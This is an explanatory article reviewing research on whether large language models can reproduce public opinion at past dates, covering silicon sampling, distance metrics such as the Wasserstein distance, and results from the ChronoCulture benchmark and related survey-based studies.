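# Can language models reproduce public opinion as it stood at a past date?

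## What it means to simulate opinion at a past date

Survey researchers measure public opinion by asking a sample of people the same question and counting how many choose each answer. Since about 2022, social scientists and some pollsters have tried a cheaper substitute, which is to ask a large language model and treat its output as if people had replied. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. It serves as a simulated respondent when it answers a survey question as if it were a person or predicts how a population would answer.

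Most work on simulated respondents concerns opinion in the present, or at the time of the comparison survey. A harder task is to simulate opinion at a specified past date, such as what Bangladeshis thought of army rule in 1996. A model that could do this reliably could be used to estimate opinion in the years between surveys, and perhaps in the decades before surveys began.

Simulating opinion at a past date is difficult because a language model learns from text written over many years, up to its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. A newspaper column from 1996, a forum thread from 2018 and a later essay looking back on both all shape the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. In post-training, developers then train the model to follow instructions and give the answers they prefer. Developers usually don't sort the text by year at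 either stage, so a prompt about 1996 draws on text from all those years.

### One person at a time, or everyone at once

The founding study, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, reproduced the response patterns of many American subgroups when given the backstories of real survey participants. In an early correction, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's answers were close to people's on average but varied far too little.

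The method is called silicon sampling, and the basic procedure has not changed much. A researcher writes out a real respondent's recorded characteristics as a short self-description ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white."), adds the survey question, and records one answer from the language model. The researcher repeats this for several hundred such personas and counts the answers to get a response distribution, which is the share of the population that chooses each option. The count is meaningful only if each answer works like a draw from the range of opinion among people who fit the description, so simulated forty-year-old Republican nurses should differ in their answers, as real ones do.

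Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested that assumption and found it false for post-trained models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. On a subset, they gave the model the same persona and question 50 times, and in 57 per cent of cases all 50 answers were identical. When asked for a random whole number between 1 and 100, the model returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes output more random, helps little because the model already assigns almost all the probability to one option.

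Post-training makes language models worse at matching a requested distribution of answers. Jang and colleagues measured this after each training stage of OLMo-2, a model family whose full training pipeline is public. The total variation distance between the requested and actual distributions, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match, rose from 0.24 before post-training to 0.44 at the end. A version of another model, Qwen2.5, did not get worse after training on trillions of further tokens of text without instruction training. The models were not good at the task before post-training either, and the comparison covers only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters.

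The same models can describe a distribution of opinion more accurately than they can reproduce it by answering as personas. When a single prompt asked GPT-4o for the percentage of Americans who would choose each option, its figures were on average 0.22 from Pew's, compared with 0.46 for the pooled personas. Drawing the personas from Pew's own respondents did not close the gap. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its description was closer, at 0.34 from Pew's figures compared with 0.49 for the personas.

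Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, also found it better to ask for percentages directly, using a larger set. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and split the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, giving 1,680 distributions to predict. For each distribution, GPT-4o-mini answered twenty times as a single member of the group and, in separate calls, estimated the percentages directly. The direct estimates were closer in 77.3 per cent of cases and took far fewer calls. Single answers were closer in some cases where the group really did agree, because a method that returns no variation is then right by accident.

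In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) included models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among them Gemini 3.7 Flash, and tested them on questions that invite people to tick every option that applies. When asked directly for population percentages, the models missed the published results by 6.27 points on average, compared with 12.39 for panels of simulated people. Doudkin also kept the personas but asked each for the probability of every option. This reduced the average error to 5.34 points, though it beat the direct request in only four of nine comparisons. The improvement over the panels therefore seems to come from asking for numbers, with or without personas. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, though the finding is unfavorable to them.

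A distribution of answers to one question doesn't show how the same person would answer the next. To address this, Huang and Li (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained a second model on whole questionnaires. The omission matters little when estimating what share of a public held a view in a given year, but sensitivity to the prompt is a bigger problem. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of getting closed-ended answers from ten open-weight models and found significant differences between the methods, so an accuracy figure applies only to the combination of model and prompt tested. Using a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that a fast sampling mode did as well as a slow one or better, but both still diverged meaningfully from human samples.

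### The target, and the surveys that supply it

Let $G_{q,c,t}(a)$ be the share of people in population $c$ who choose answer $a$ to question $q$ at date $t$. The simulation should reproduce the shares for all answers. The task depends on specifying the question, the population and the date. Without a population, there is no public to compare with, and without a date, the model could give the opinion of any year or a blend of several. Temporal fidelity requires the simulated distribution to be close to $G$ at the target date and to change with $G$ between dates.

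The formula behind silicon sampling shows where the date gets in. Argyle and colleagues estimate the distribution of votes $V$ by averaging over backstories $B$:

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

Argyle and colleagues wanted to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the country, so they replaced the model's own mix of backstories, $P(B)$, with the mix in a nationally representative survey. But $P(B)$ changes over time as generations die and others grow up, and $P(V\mid B)$ changes when people of the same background change their minds. A researcher simulating opinion in 1996 can take the backstories from a 1996 sample, but $P(V\mid B)$ still comes from the model's weights, and Argyle and colleagues noted that the training text is a snapshot from a fixed point in time.

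Naming a place in the prompt can shift that second factor. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Testing whether naming a year has a similar effect requires surveys that have asked the same public the same question more than once.

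Three survey programmes supply most of that record. The General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC runs in the United States, has data from 1972 to 2024. Several recent works use it, including *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). The other two programmes are international, and *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pairs answers from two different years, describes their schedules. The World Values Survey has completed seven waves between 1981 and 2022. The International Social Survey Programme covers one topic a year and returns to each about once a decade; it asked about the role of government in 1985, 1990, 1996, 2006 and 2016.

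"Truth" here means the best available record of public opinion. Analysts weight survey answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population, and they usually drop people who replied "don't know". The date can also be imprecise. Fieldwork for the latest World Values Survey wave ran from 2017 to 2022, with different countries surveyed in different years.

### Three ways to get the date wrong

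Event leakage occurs when knowledge of something that happened after the target date shapes a model's answer. For example, suppose a model is asked how many British office workers in January 2020 wanted to work from home. If its training text runs to 2024, that text includes years of writing about lockdowns, and the model's estimate can reflect a habit that most of those workers had not yet tried.

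Attitude leakage can occur even when a model mentions no later event. For example, a simulated clerk of 1970 might object to a colleague smoking at the next desk. The answer would refer to nothing after 1970, but the objection itself would be anachronistic if few real clerks of the time would have complained. Post-training may be a second source of such norms, because the people who judge which answers are preferable hold the attitudes of their own day.

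A model is stale when the target date, usually the present, falls after its training cutoff. If the model is frozen, meaning its weights are no longer updated, the gap between its answers and current opinion grows each year. For example, a model trained on text up to 2021 will answer a question about children doing homework with a chatbot using the writing of people who had never used one. The same model may still reproduce the opinion of 2021 accurately.

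The distinction matters because the obvious remedies do not cover all of these cases. A date restriction, an instruction to answer as of a past date and ignore everything later, at least addresses the kind of knowledge that causes event leakage. It is much less clear what a model would have to ignore to keep a later attitude out of its answers. No instruction can supply opinions that people formed after the cutoff.

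### Reciting a table and simulating a public

A model can answer a test survey correctly in two ways. Its training text may contain the survey's published results, which the model can repeat exactly or roughly, but this is recall rather than simulation. The model simulates opinion when it combines what it has learned about the population into an estimate that it could also make if no results had been published.

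It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it is simulating past opinion or recalling published results. The Cooperative Election Study appeared in March 2023, before GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff of October 2023, so Gong and colleagues concede that its summary statistics may have leaked into the training data, although they think it unlikely that the model saw tables for their particular groups. When Doudkin asked models for the published tables, they declined, but they could still have partly memorized a figure and adjusted it. *Beyond Averages* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of whole distributions for typically relying on public datasets, which leaves it unclear whether the results hold for data outside the training text.

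Doudkin's better test used results that appear in no published table. From the raw data of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, he computed how three narrow demographic groups had answered a question about recent life events. Reciting the national result for each group gave an average error of 7.00 points, compared with 7.47 for the model's direct estimate and 7.65 for the better of two ways of simulating people. A test on national results would have missed this failure, because there a model can answer correctly by reciting. Three groups is a small sample, and a later, exploratory run on thirty groups was somewhat more favorable to the models. The simulated answers tended to be higher for groups whose real answers were higher, so the models had learned something about the differences between people. But the levels were off, and reciting the national result still gave a smaller error.

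This difficulty is worse for past dates, because nearly every survey wave that could serve as a test has been public for years. Someone who wants only the 1996 figure can use a recited answer, but could also look it up in the published table. The reason to simulate opinion is to estimate it for years and places that no survey reached, and a high score on published waves guarantees little there. Published tables also give the year of each result, so a model that recited them faithfully would reproduce every recorded change. Where a model misses those changes, it cannot be reciting the tables very well either.

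### Measuring the distance between two publics

Total variation distance has a drawback for questions with ordered answers because it gives the same weight to a move from "very bad" to "fairly bad" as to a move from "very bad" to "very good". The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order by measuring what share of responses would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

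Let the options be $a_1<a_2<\dots<a_K$, and let $F_p(a_j)$ be the share of distribution $p$ at or below option $a_j$. The normalized distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$W(p,q)=\frac{1}{a_K-a_1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\bigl|F_p(a_j)-F_q(a_j)\bigr|\,(a_{j+1}-a_j)$$

Dividing by the length of the scale keeps the result between 0, when the two distributions are identical, and 1, when everyone in one public chooses one end of the scale and everyone in the other chooses the opposite end. It also allows results from four-point and ten-point questions to be compared.

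For example, respondents said whether army rule was a good or bad way of governing Bangladesh. Saha and colleagues give the answers for two years, as percentages.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | 1996, running total | 2018, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
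| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

(The 2018 shares add up to 100.1 because of rounding.) Neighbouring options are one step apart, so the gaps add up to 12.1 + 32.2 + 31.3 = 75.6 points, or 0.756 of a step. The scale is three steps long, so this is 0.756 / 3 = 0.252 of its length. The average answer moved about three-quarters of a step towards approving of army rule. "Very bad" remained the most common answer, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have shown no change.

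Suppose a model gives the 2018 distribution whichever year the prompt names. Its error would be zero for 2018 and 0.252 for 1996, and it would report no change between the two years. A second hypothetical model is wrong in both years, each time putting ten points too many on "very good" and ten too few on "very bad".

| | Error for 1996 | Error for 2018 | Change between the years |
|---|---|---|---|
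| Survey | – | – | 0.252 |
| Model that repeats 2018 | 0.252 | 0 | 0 |
| Model ten points too favourable in both years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.252 |

The two models have similar average errors, 0.126 and 0.10. A test on 2018 alone would favor the first, which matches that year perfectly but is useless as a guide to how opinion moved. The second reproduces the movement exactly, although it gets the level of opinion wrong.

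The first model cannot match both surveys, whichever single distribution it gives. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the model's errors for the two years must add up to at least 0.252, the distance between the surveys. On a question where opinion shifted by only 0.02, a static model can look excellent at both dates, so a fair test of temporal fidelity needs questions on which opinion changed substantially.

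## Tests on the same question in two different years

*ChronoCulture*, by Saha and colleagues, contains 10,360 pairs of survey results. Each pair gives the full distribution of one country's answers to one question in the earliest and latest usable years. The 408 questions come from the World Values Survey since 1995 and the International Social Survey Programme since 1985, and they cover 72 countries. Every question has ordered answers and at least 500 respondents per country and round. The hardest pairs are the 2,218 in which a country's answers moved by at least a tenth of the length of the answer scale.

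For each pair, a model receives two prompts that are identical except for the year, and it must return a percentage for every answer option. For France, it must estimate how people in 2010 and in 2020 would respond to the claim that society worries too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs. In the real surveys, the share who strongly agreed fell from 16.5 to 3.0 per cent. The six models were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.8-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.

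The human shift is the distance between what the public said in the older year and in the newer one:

$$d_h = W(G_{\text{old}}, G_{\text{new}})$$

Here $G$ is the survey's distribution and $W$ is the normalized Wasserstein distance. Saha and colleagues call a pair stable if the shift is at most 0.03 (2,607 pairs), moderate if it is between 0.03 and 0.10 (5,535), strong from 0.10 up to 0.20 (1,828), and very strong at 0.20 or more (390). The 0.03 threshold roughly matches the sampling noise in the surveys. Two random samples of 500 people from an unchanged public typically differ by 0.016, and for most questions they rarely differ by more than about 0.034. Sampling alone could not plausibly produce any of the strong or very strong shifts.

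Many earlier benchmarks score only the most common answer, which hides most of this movement. That answer stayed the same in 68.2 per cent of pairs where opinion shifted. It can also change when opinion barely moves. Between 1987 and 1992, Americans' most common view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" to "strong", though the distribution moved by only 0.024. When Llama had to name just the most common answer, it was right for both years in 86.3 per cent of stable pairs. Where that answer had changed, it was right for both years in only 11.9 per cent of strong shifts and 14.8 per cent of very strong ones. Even when it chose correctly, its predicted distributions often captured less than half of the shift.

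### Accuracy at both dates

A wrong prediction for 1996 might only mean that the model has little information about the country at all. To separate that problem from a failure to follow change, Saha and colleagues first asked each question without a year. They measured how far this undated prediction lay from the nearest survey:

$$K = \min_{t} W(P_{\text{undated}}, G_t)$$

For each model, the study kept the 75 per cent of question-country combinations with the smallest $K$, which left 7,767 pairs. A dated prediction counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result for its year. In the table below, the first four columns of figures give the share of pairs in which both predictions were accurate. The last two cover all pairs with at least a moderate shift.

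| Model | Stable | Moderate | Strong | Very strong | Both nearer the same year's survey | Each nearer its own year's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.1% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 11.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 55.9% | 31.1% | 13.7% | 84.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 66.4% | 37.0% | 19.5% | 79.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3% | 44.4% | 23.4% | 10.4% | 84.4% | 10.3% |
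| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.3% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 18.5% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 50.7% | 27.8% | 9.7% | 87.5% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.4 did best throughout, but even its accuracy fell from four pairs in five to one in five. High accuracy on stable and moderate pairs does not show that a model follows change. Saha and colleagues also scored each model's undated prediction as its answer for both years. This static answer was right for both years in 64 to 88 per cent of stable pairs and 48 to 68 per cent of moderate ones, more often than the dated predictions were.

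The order reverses for larger shifts. The static answer passed in 16 to 25 per cent of strong shifts, compared with 23 to 37 per cent for dated predictions, and it never passed for a very strong one. Passing there is practically impossible for the static answer, because its errors for the two years must add up to at least 0.20 and the tolerance allows only 0.10 for each. The 10 to 20 per cent of very strong shifts that models got right in both years are therefore evidence that they adjusted their predictions usefully.

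The choice of 0.10 as the tolerance strongly affects the accuracy figures. At 0.05, Llama was right for both years in 19.0 per cent of pairs where opinion was stable and 1.2 per cent of pairs where it shifted very strongly. At 0.20, the figures were 96.5 and 57.5 per cent, because a model can then give the same answer for both years and be counted right wherever opinion moved by up to 0.40. Accuracy fell with larger shifts for every model at every tolerance tested.

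The last two columns of the table don't depend on a tolerance. In about 80 to 87 per cent of shifted pairs, both predictions were nearer to the same year's survey, and this was the older survey almost as often as the newer one. In 9 to 15 per cent, each prediction was nearer to the survey from its own year. In another 3.5 to 5.7 per cent, each was nearer to the survey from the other year. If the year in the prompt moved predictions at random, correct and reversed matches would be equally common. Correct matches were at least about twice as common, so the year has some effect in the right direction.

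When the shift is small, a model can predict the change correctly and still do badly on this comparison. Suppose the average answer rose from 0.50 to 0.55 of the way along the scale and a model predicted a rise from 0.57 to 0.62. Both predictions would be nearer to the newer survey, even though the predicted change was exactly right. Moderate shifts make up about 70 per cent of Llama's shifted pairs, so predictions that are too high or too low in both years probably account for part of the 80 to 87 per cent. For very strong shifts, the share of pairs with each prediction nearer its own year rose to between 19 and 30 per cent.

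### How far the predictions move, and in which direction

The model shift is the distance between a model's two predictions, and the magnitude ratio compares it with the human shift:

$$d_m = W(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}), \qquad r = \frac{d_m}{d_h}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicted as much change as there was. It could still be change in the wrong direction, so Saha and colleagues compute a separate measure from the running totals, the share of people at or below each option. Let $F$ be the list of running totals for a distribution. The real and predicted changes are then

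$$\mathbf{g} = F(G_{\text{new}}) - F(G_{\text{old}}), \qquad \mathbf{p} = F(P_{\text{new}}) - F(P_{\text{old}})$$

and the direction measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{g},\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

The direction score is 1 when predicted and real opinion move the same way along the scale, 0 when their movements are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In Bangladesh, the running totals for approval of army rule rose by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points between 1996 and 2018. A model that predicted rises of 5, 10 and 10 points would score 0.997 for direction, but its magnitude ratio would be 0.33.

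The results for real models look much like that example. The ratio and direction figures below are medians.

| Model | Direction: moderate | Direction: strong | Direction: very strong | Ratio: moderate | Ratio: strong | Ratio: very strong | Identical predictions, very strong shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 28.3% |
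| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 33.2% |

When the real shift was larger, models more often moved in the right direction but captured a smaller share of the shift. For very strong shifts, the typical prediction that moved at all covered between a quarter and two-fifths of the real shift. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) measured a country's values as a whole in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* and also found that models capture only part of the change.

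Both medians exclude the pairs for which a model gave identical predictions for the two years. The direction measure has to exclude them because they have no direction, but the ratio can include them as a predicted change of zero. When Saha and colleagues included them, the median ratio was at most 0.46 for every model and every size of shift. For Llama it was 0.32 for moderate shifts and 0.30 for both strong and very strong ones. So for Llama, at least, the falling share comes largely from the exclusion, and about 30 per cent of the change is the better figure for all three sizes of shift.

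The exclusion also makes models hard to compare. GPT-5.4 has the lowest ratio in the table for very strong shifts but the best accuracy. It rarely gave the same answer for both years, so its small changes count towards the median, while the median for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the third of cases in which that model's answer didn't change.

Underestimation is less certain for small shifts. The median ratio for moderate shifts rose above 1 in four of the six models when tighter boundaries defined them as shifts between 0.02 and 0.075. Models also predicted changes that didn't happen. In 30 to 36 per cent of stable pairs, the two predictions differed by more than 0.03, and for Llama on World Values Survey questions the figure was 49 per cent. A small predicted change is therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

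### What naming the year adds

The undated prompts also show a model's default date, which is the survey year its answers most resemble when the prompt doesn't name a year. The newest survey was the closest in 46 to 48 per cent of cases and the oldest in 37 to 38 per cent. More than half of the undated predictions were closest to an earlier year, but many questions had several earlier years and only one newest year. Saha and colleagues compared Llama's results with picking a survey year at random. The newest year was closest in 54.6 per cent of cases where a question had two survey years, against 50 per cent by chance, and in 36.3 per cent where it had three or more, against 30.9 per cent by chance. Llama's default date leans only slightly towards the present and varies from question to question.

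To find out whether a date in the prompt helps, they subtracted the error of the dated prediction from the error of the undated one:

$$b_t = W(P_{\text{undated}}, G_t) - W(P_t, G_t)$$

A positive value means that naming year $t$ brought the prediction closer to that year's survey. The last two columns below give the average gain for very strong shifts, as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Model | Older year: helped / hurt | Newer year: helped / hurt | Average gain, older year | Average gain, newer year |
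|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.4% / 41.7% | 33.3% / 40.7% | +3.28 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% / 31.6% | 22.8% / 25.6% | +3.47 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% / 43.7% | 41.7% / 40.3% | +3.62 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30.3% / 31.0% | 26.2% / 31.0% | +3.20 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 31.8% / 30.8% | 22.3% / 26.9% | +4.55 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.5% / 29.3% | 20.4% / 24.7% | +2.96 | +0.04 |

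Naming a year improved 20 to 44 per cent of predictions and worsened about as many. It usually left the rest unchanged. For the newer year, GPT-4o, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer with and without the date at least half the time. The clear exception was the older year of a very strong shift, where the date improved the average prediction of all six models and helped at least about twice as often as it hurt. The gain was small, at 0.03 to 0.05 of the scale when opinion had moved by at least 0.20.

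Averaged over all shifts, naming a year appeared to make most models' predictions slightly worse. The filter probably causes much of this. It keeps the combinations whose undated prediction was close to some survey, and the benefit formula then compares the dated predictions with that same undated one. Some of the undated predictions were close by luck, which puts the dated ones at a disadvantage. Saha and colleagues reran the analysis for Llama with different filters, and the average effect of naming the older year went from −1.31 hundredths with half the combinations kept to −0.78 with three-quarters and −0.01 with all of them. For the newer year it went from −0.99 to −0.69 to −0.30. Without the filter, the harm nearly disappears, but there is still no average benefit. The filter also raises the static answer's score in the accuracy test, since that answer is the undated prediction. Accuracy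 still declines with larger shifts when the filter is removed. On all 10,360 pairs, Llama was right for both years in 48.9 per cent of stable cases and 10.0 per cent of cases with very strong shifts.

Other wording in the prompt affected the predictions more than the date did. On 300 pairs, Saha and colleagues rephrased Llama's instructions, asking it to estimate the answers of a nationally representative survey or of 100 adults. The predictions moved by 0.069 and 0.060 on average, as much as a moderate shift in real opinion. Repeating the original prompt moved them by only 0.0026, so random variation can't explain the larger changes. Both years of a pair got the same rewording, and the main patterns held under each version. But a researcher who compares an estimate for 1996 from one prompt with an estimate for 2018 from another could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change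 in opinion.

### Family life is easier than politics

Models followed change much better on some subjects than on others. When the shift in opinion was strong or very strong, they were right for both years in 40 per cent of International Social Survey pairs about the family, compared with 20 per cent for social inequality and 22 per cent for the role of government. The gap in accuracy between stable and shifting opinion was widest for the World Values Survey's questions on democracy and political engagement. These were among the easiest questions when opinion was stable, with 71 per cent of pairs right for both years. After a large shift, accuracy fell to 17 per cent, the lowest of any topic, with a range from 11 to 23 per cent across models.

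The models also predicted the direction of change better for family than for political and economic topics. When opinion had shifted a lot and a model's prediction changed, the change was in the right direction 94 per cent of the time for family, but only 45 to 52 per cent of the time for democracy, social inequality and work, which is no better than chance. Models left their prediction unchanged in 34 to 51 per cent of cases on those three topics, compared with 11 per cent for family.

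The size of the real shifts doesn't explain this, since family questions had the largest average shift of any International Social Survey topic. Models may be applying a general expectation about how societies change, though Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation. Views on gender roles and family life have moved in the same direction for decades in many countries, and people have written about that trend at length, while trust in government or support for a strong leader can rise in one decade and fall in the next. A model that always predicted more liberal attitudes in later years would do well on family questions and roughly at chance on political ones, without any information about a particular country and year.

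The regional results fit that explanation, though they would also fit a simple shortage of text. For stable World Values Survey pairs, accuracy was almost the same for Western countries (71 per cent), the Middle East and North Africa (72) and Sub-Saharan Africa (73). After large shifts, accuracy was highest in Western countries, at 35 per cent. Latin America (29 per cent) and Eastern Europe and Central Asia (28) came next, ahead of East Asia (21) and Sub-Saharan Africa (19). It was lowest, at 16 per cent, in both South and Southeast Asia and the Middle East and North Africa. Predictions for Sub-Saharan Africa moved in the right direction only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 77 per cent for Western countries and Latin America. The accuracy gap was much smaller in the International Social Survey data, with 30 per cent for Western countries and 23 to 29 per cent for the other regions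 that had enough pairs.

The six models largely agreed on which subjects were difficult when opinion had shifted a lot. For World Values Survey topics, their agreement was 0.68 for large shifts but only 0.16 for stable pairs, on a scale from 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The weakness therefore seems to come more from something the models share, such as similar training text, than from a quirk of any one model.

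### Could the models have memorized the tables?

The published results for these questions may have been in the models' training data. If the models could recall each year's results, they would be as accurate after a large shift in opinion as after a small one, each of their two predictions would match the result for its year, and naming the year would help a great deal. Saha and colleagues found none of these three patterns.

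The results better fit a looser kind of recall, in which a model has absorbed one round's figures, or a blend of several, and returns them whatever year the prompt names. Such a model would do well on stable pairs, and both its predictions would lie near the same survey. But the predictions look too inaccurate to be copies of even one round. The median distance between Llama's undated prediction and the nearest survey was 0.079 for combinations with two available years and 0.053 for those with five, which is three to five times the typical distance between two random samples from the same public. A model could still start from a partly recalled figure and adjust it, which Doudkin could not rule out either.

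Recall should also depend on how often the material appears in the training text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reported stronger signs of memorization for two psychological questionnaires whose main papers had about 12,600 and 7,100 citations than for two with about 4,200 and 3,400. That work studied the questionnaires themselves, and survey results may behave differently. If they don't, models should be most accurate for the countries whose results people discuss most, presumably Western ones. Models were not most accurate for Western countries on stable pairs. Their greater accuracy for Western countries after large shifts could come from recall, or as easily from the larger amount of writing about how Western attitudes have changed.

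Direct checks for memorization are weak so far. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of models' knowledge of population distributions, looked for questions whose text was unusually predictable to a model and that the model also answered unusually well. It reported no evidence of memorized question-answer pairs in two small models, LLaMA3 8B and Phi-4, based on the absence of a positive correlation between score and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the question's text is to the model. But memorization would produce a negative correlation, so this result does not show whether the models had memorized the answers.

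Two better tests are possible. The data in *ChronoCulture* end in 2022, and the next round of the World Values Survey had not appeared when Saha and colleagues wrote. Once that round appears, researchers can use it to test models whose training ended earlier, although this would test how well models predict recent opinion rather than how well they reconstruct opinion from a distant date. For distant dates, researchers could follow Doudkin and compute the answers of narrow groups from the raw data. Old survey files allow many such breakdowns that nobody has printed.

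### Why steady accuracy between survey rounds proves little

An earlier comparison of survey rounds seems more reassuring. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models answer as individual respondents from the International Social Survey Programme and counted how often the model chose the same answer as the real person. The prompt included dozens of personal details, such as year of birth and age, but not the survey year. For seven topics, they ran Llama-3.3-70B on two rounds about ten years apart.

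| Subject | Earlier round | Later round | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 34.69% (2010) | 35.97% (2020) | +1.28 |
| Health | 38.64% (2011) | 36.16% (2021) | −2.48 |
| National identity | 39.41% (2003) | 38.19% (2013) | −1.22 |
| Religion | 39.31% (2008) | 41.26% (2018) | +1.95 |
| Role of government | 37.91% (2006) | 39.19% (2016) | +1.28 |
| Social inequality | 37.09% (2009) | 35.73% (2019) | −1.36 |
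| Work | 43.70% (2005) | 38.80% (2015) | −4.90 |
| Average | 38.68% | 37.90% | −0.78 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that accuracy did not drift systematically over time, but a model's accuracy can stay steady even when it fails to follow changes in public opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of a public agrees with a statement in 2006 and 40 per cent in 2016. If a model has a random half of its simulated respondents agree in both years, it matches $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$ of the real answers each time, despite missing the 20-point swing. Averaging over dozens of questions can also hide change, because a model whose answers never change gains accuracy where the public shifts towards those answers and loses it where the public shifts away. Wang and colleagues note that their benchmark cannot track long-term changes in attitudes.

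The differences between rounds are no easier to interpret, because when a public grows more united on a question, anyone who guesses the most common answer will be right more often, whether or not they know the year. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) criticize SocioBench and similar benchmarks for not comparing models with a predictor that uses no language model. The simplest predictor they use is a table of how people with the same demographic characteristics usually answer. The four models they tested did no better than this table on American attitudes and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on values across 63 countries. A similar table for each round would show how predictable answers were that year, and whether the 4.90-point drop on work reflects a change in the public or a weakness of the model.

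## Tests against the path of a whole country's values

Comparing answers to one question from two different years cannot show when opinion moved in between, or whether it moved one way and then came back. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries through three or four waves of the World Values Survey between 1999 and 2023, for a total of 134 national surveys. They reduced each survey to a point on a map of national values, then tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus could trace each country's path from point to point.

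### How ten questions become a position

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much people value religion, obedience and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. An earlier paper, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), used the map's ten questions to assess models, but compared them only with each country's most recent data.

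The ten questions supply thirteen components, because a question about the qualities children should learn at home counts four times.

| Axis | Components |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God; whether abortion can be justified; national pride; respect for authority; whether children should learn independence, determination, religious faith or obedience |
| Survival to self-expression | Whether homosexuality can be justified; happiness; trust in other people; signing petitions; whether free speech and a say in government matter more than order and stable prices |

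A country's position on an axis is the average of its components, after a conversion that puts them all on the same scale:

$$x=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\frac{m_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the country's average answer, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation among respondents from all the surveys. The sign $s_i$ is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher value always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, on a scale from 1 to 10, respondents rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 3.58 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.21. If a country's average rises from 3.58 to 5.19, that component rises by half a standard deviation. The component is one of five on its axis, so the country moves by 0.10 along that axis.

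If the share of people who trust others fell by 22 percentage points over the same years, the country would not move on the map, because the two changes would cancel out. The map also doesn't show when a public splits into opposing camps while its average stays the same. It is a coarser measure than the full response distributions that Saha and colleagues compared, but averaging over many questions makes it less sensitive to an error on any one question.

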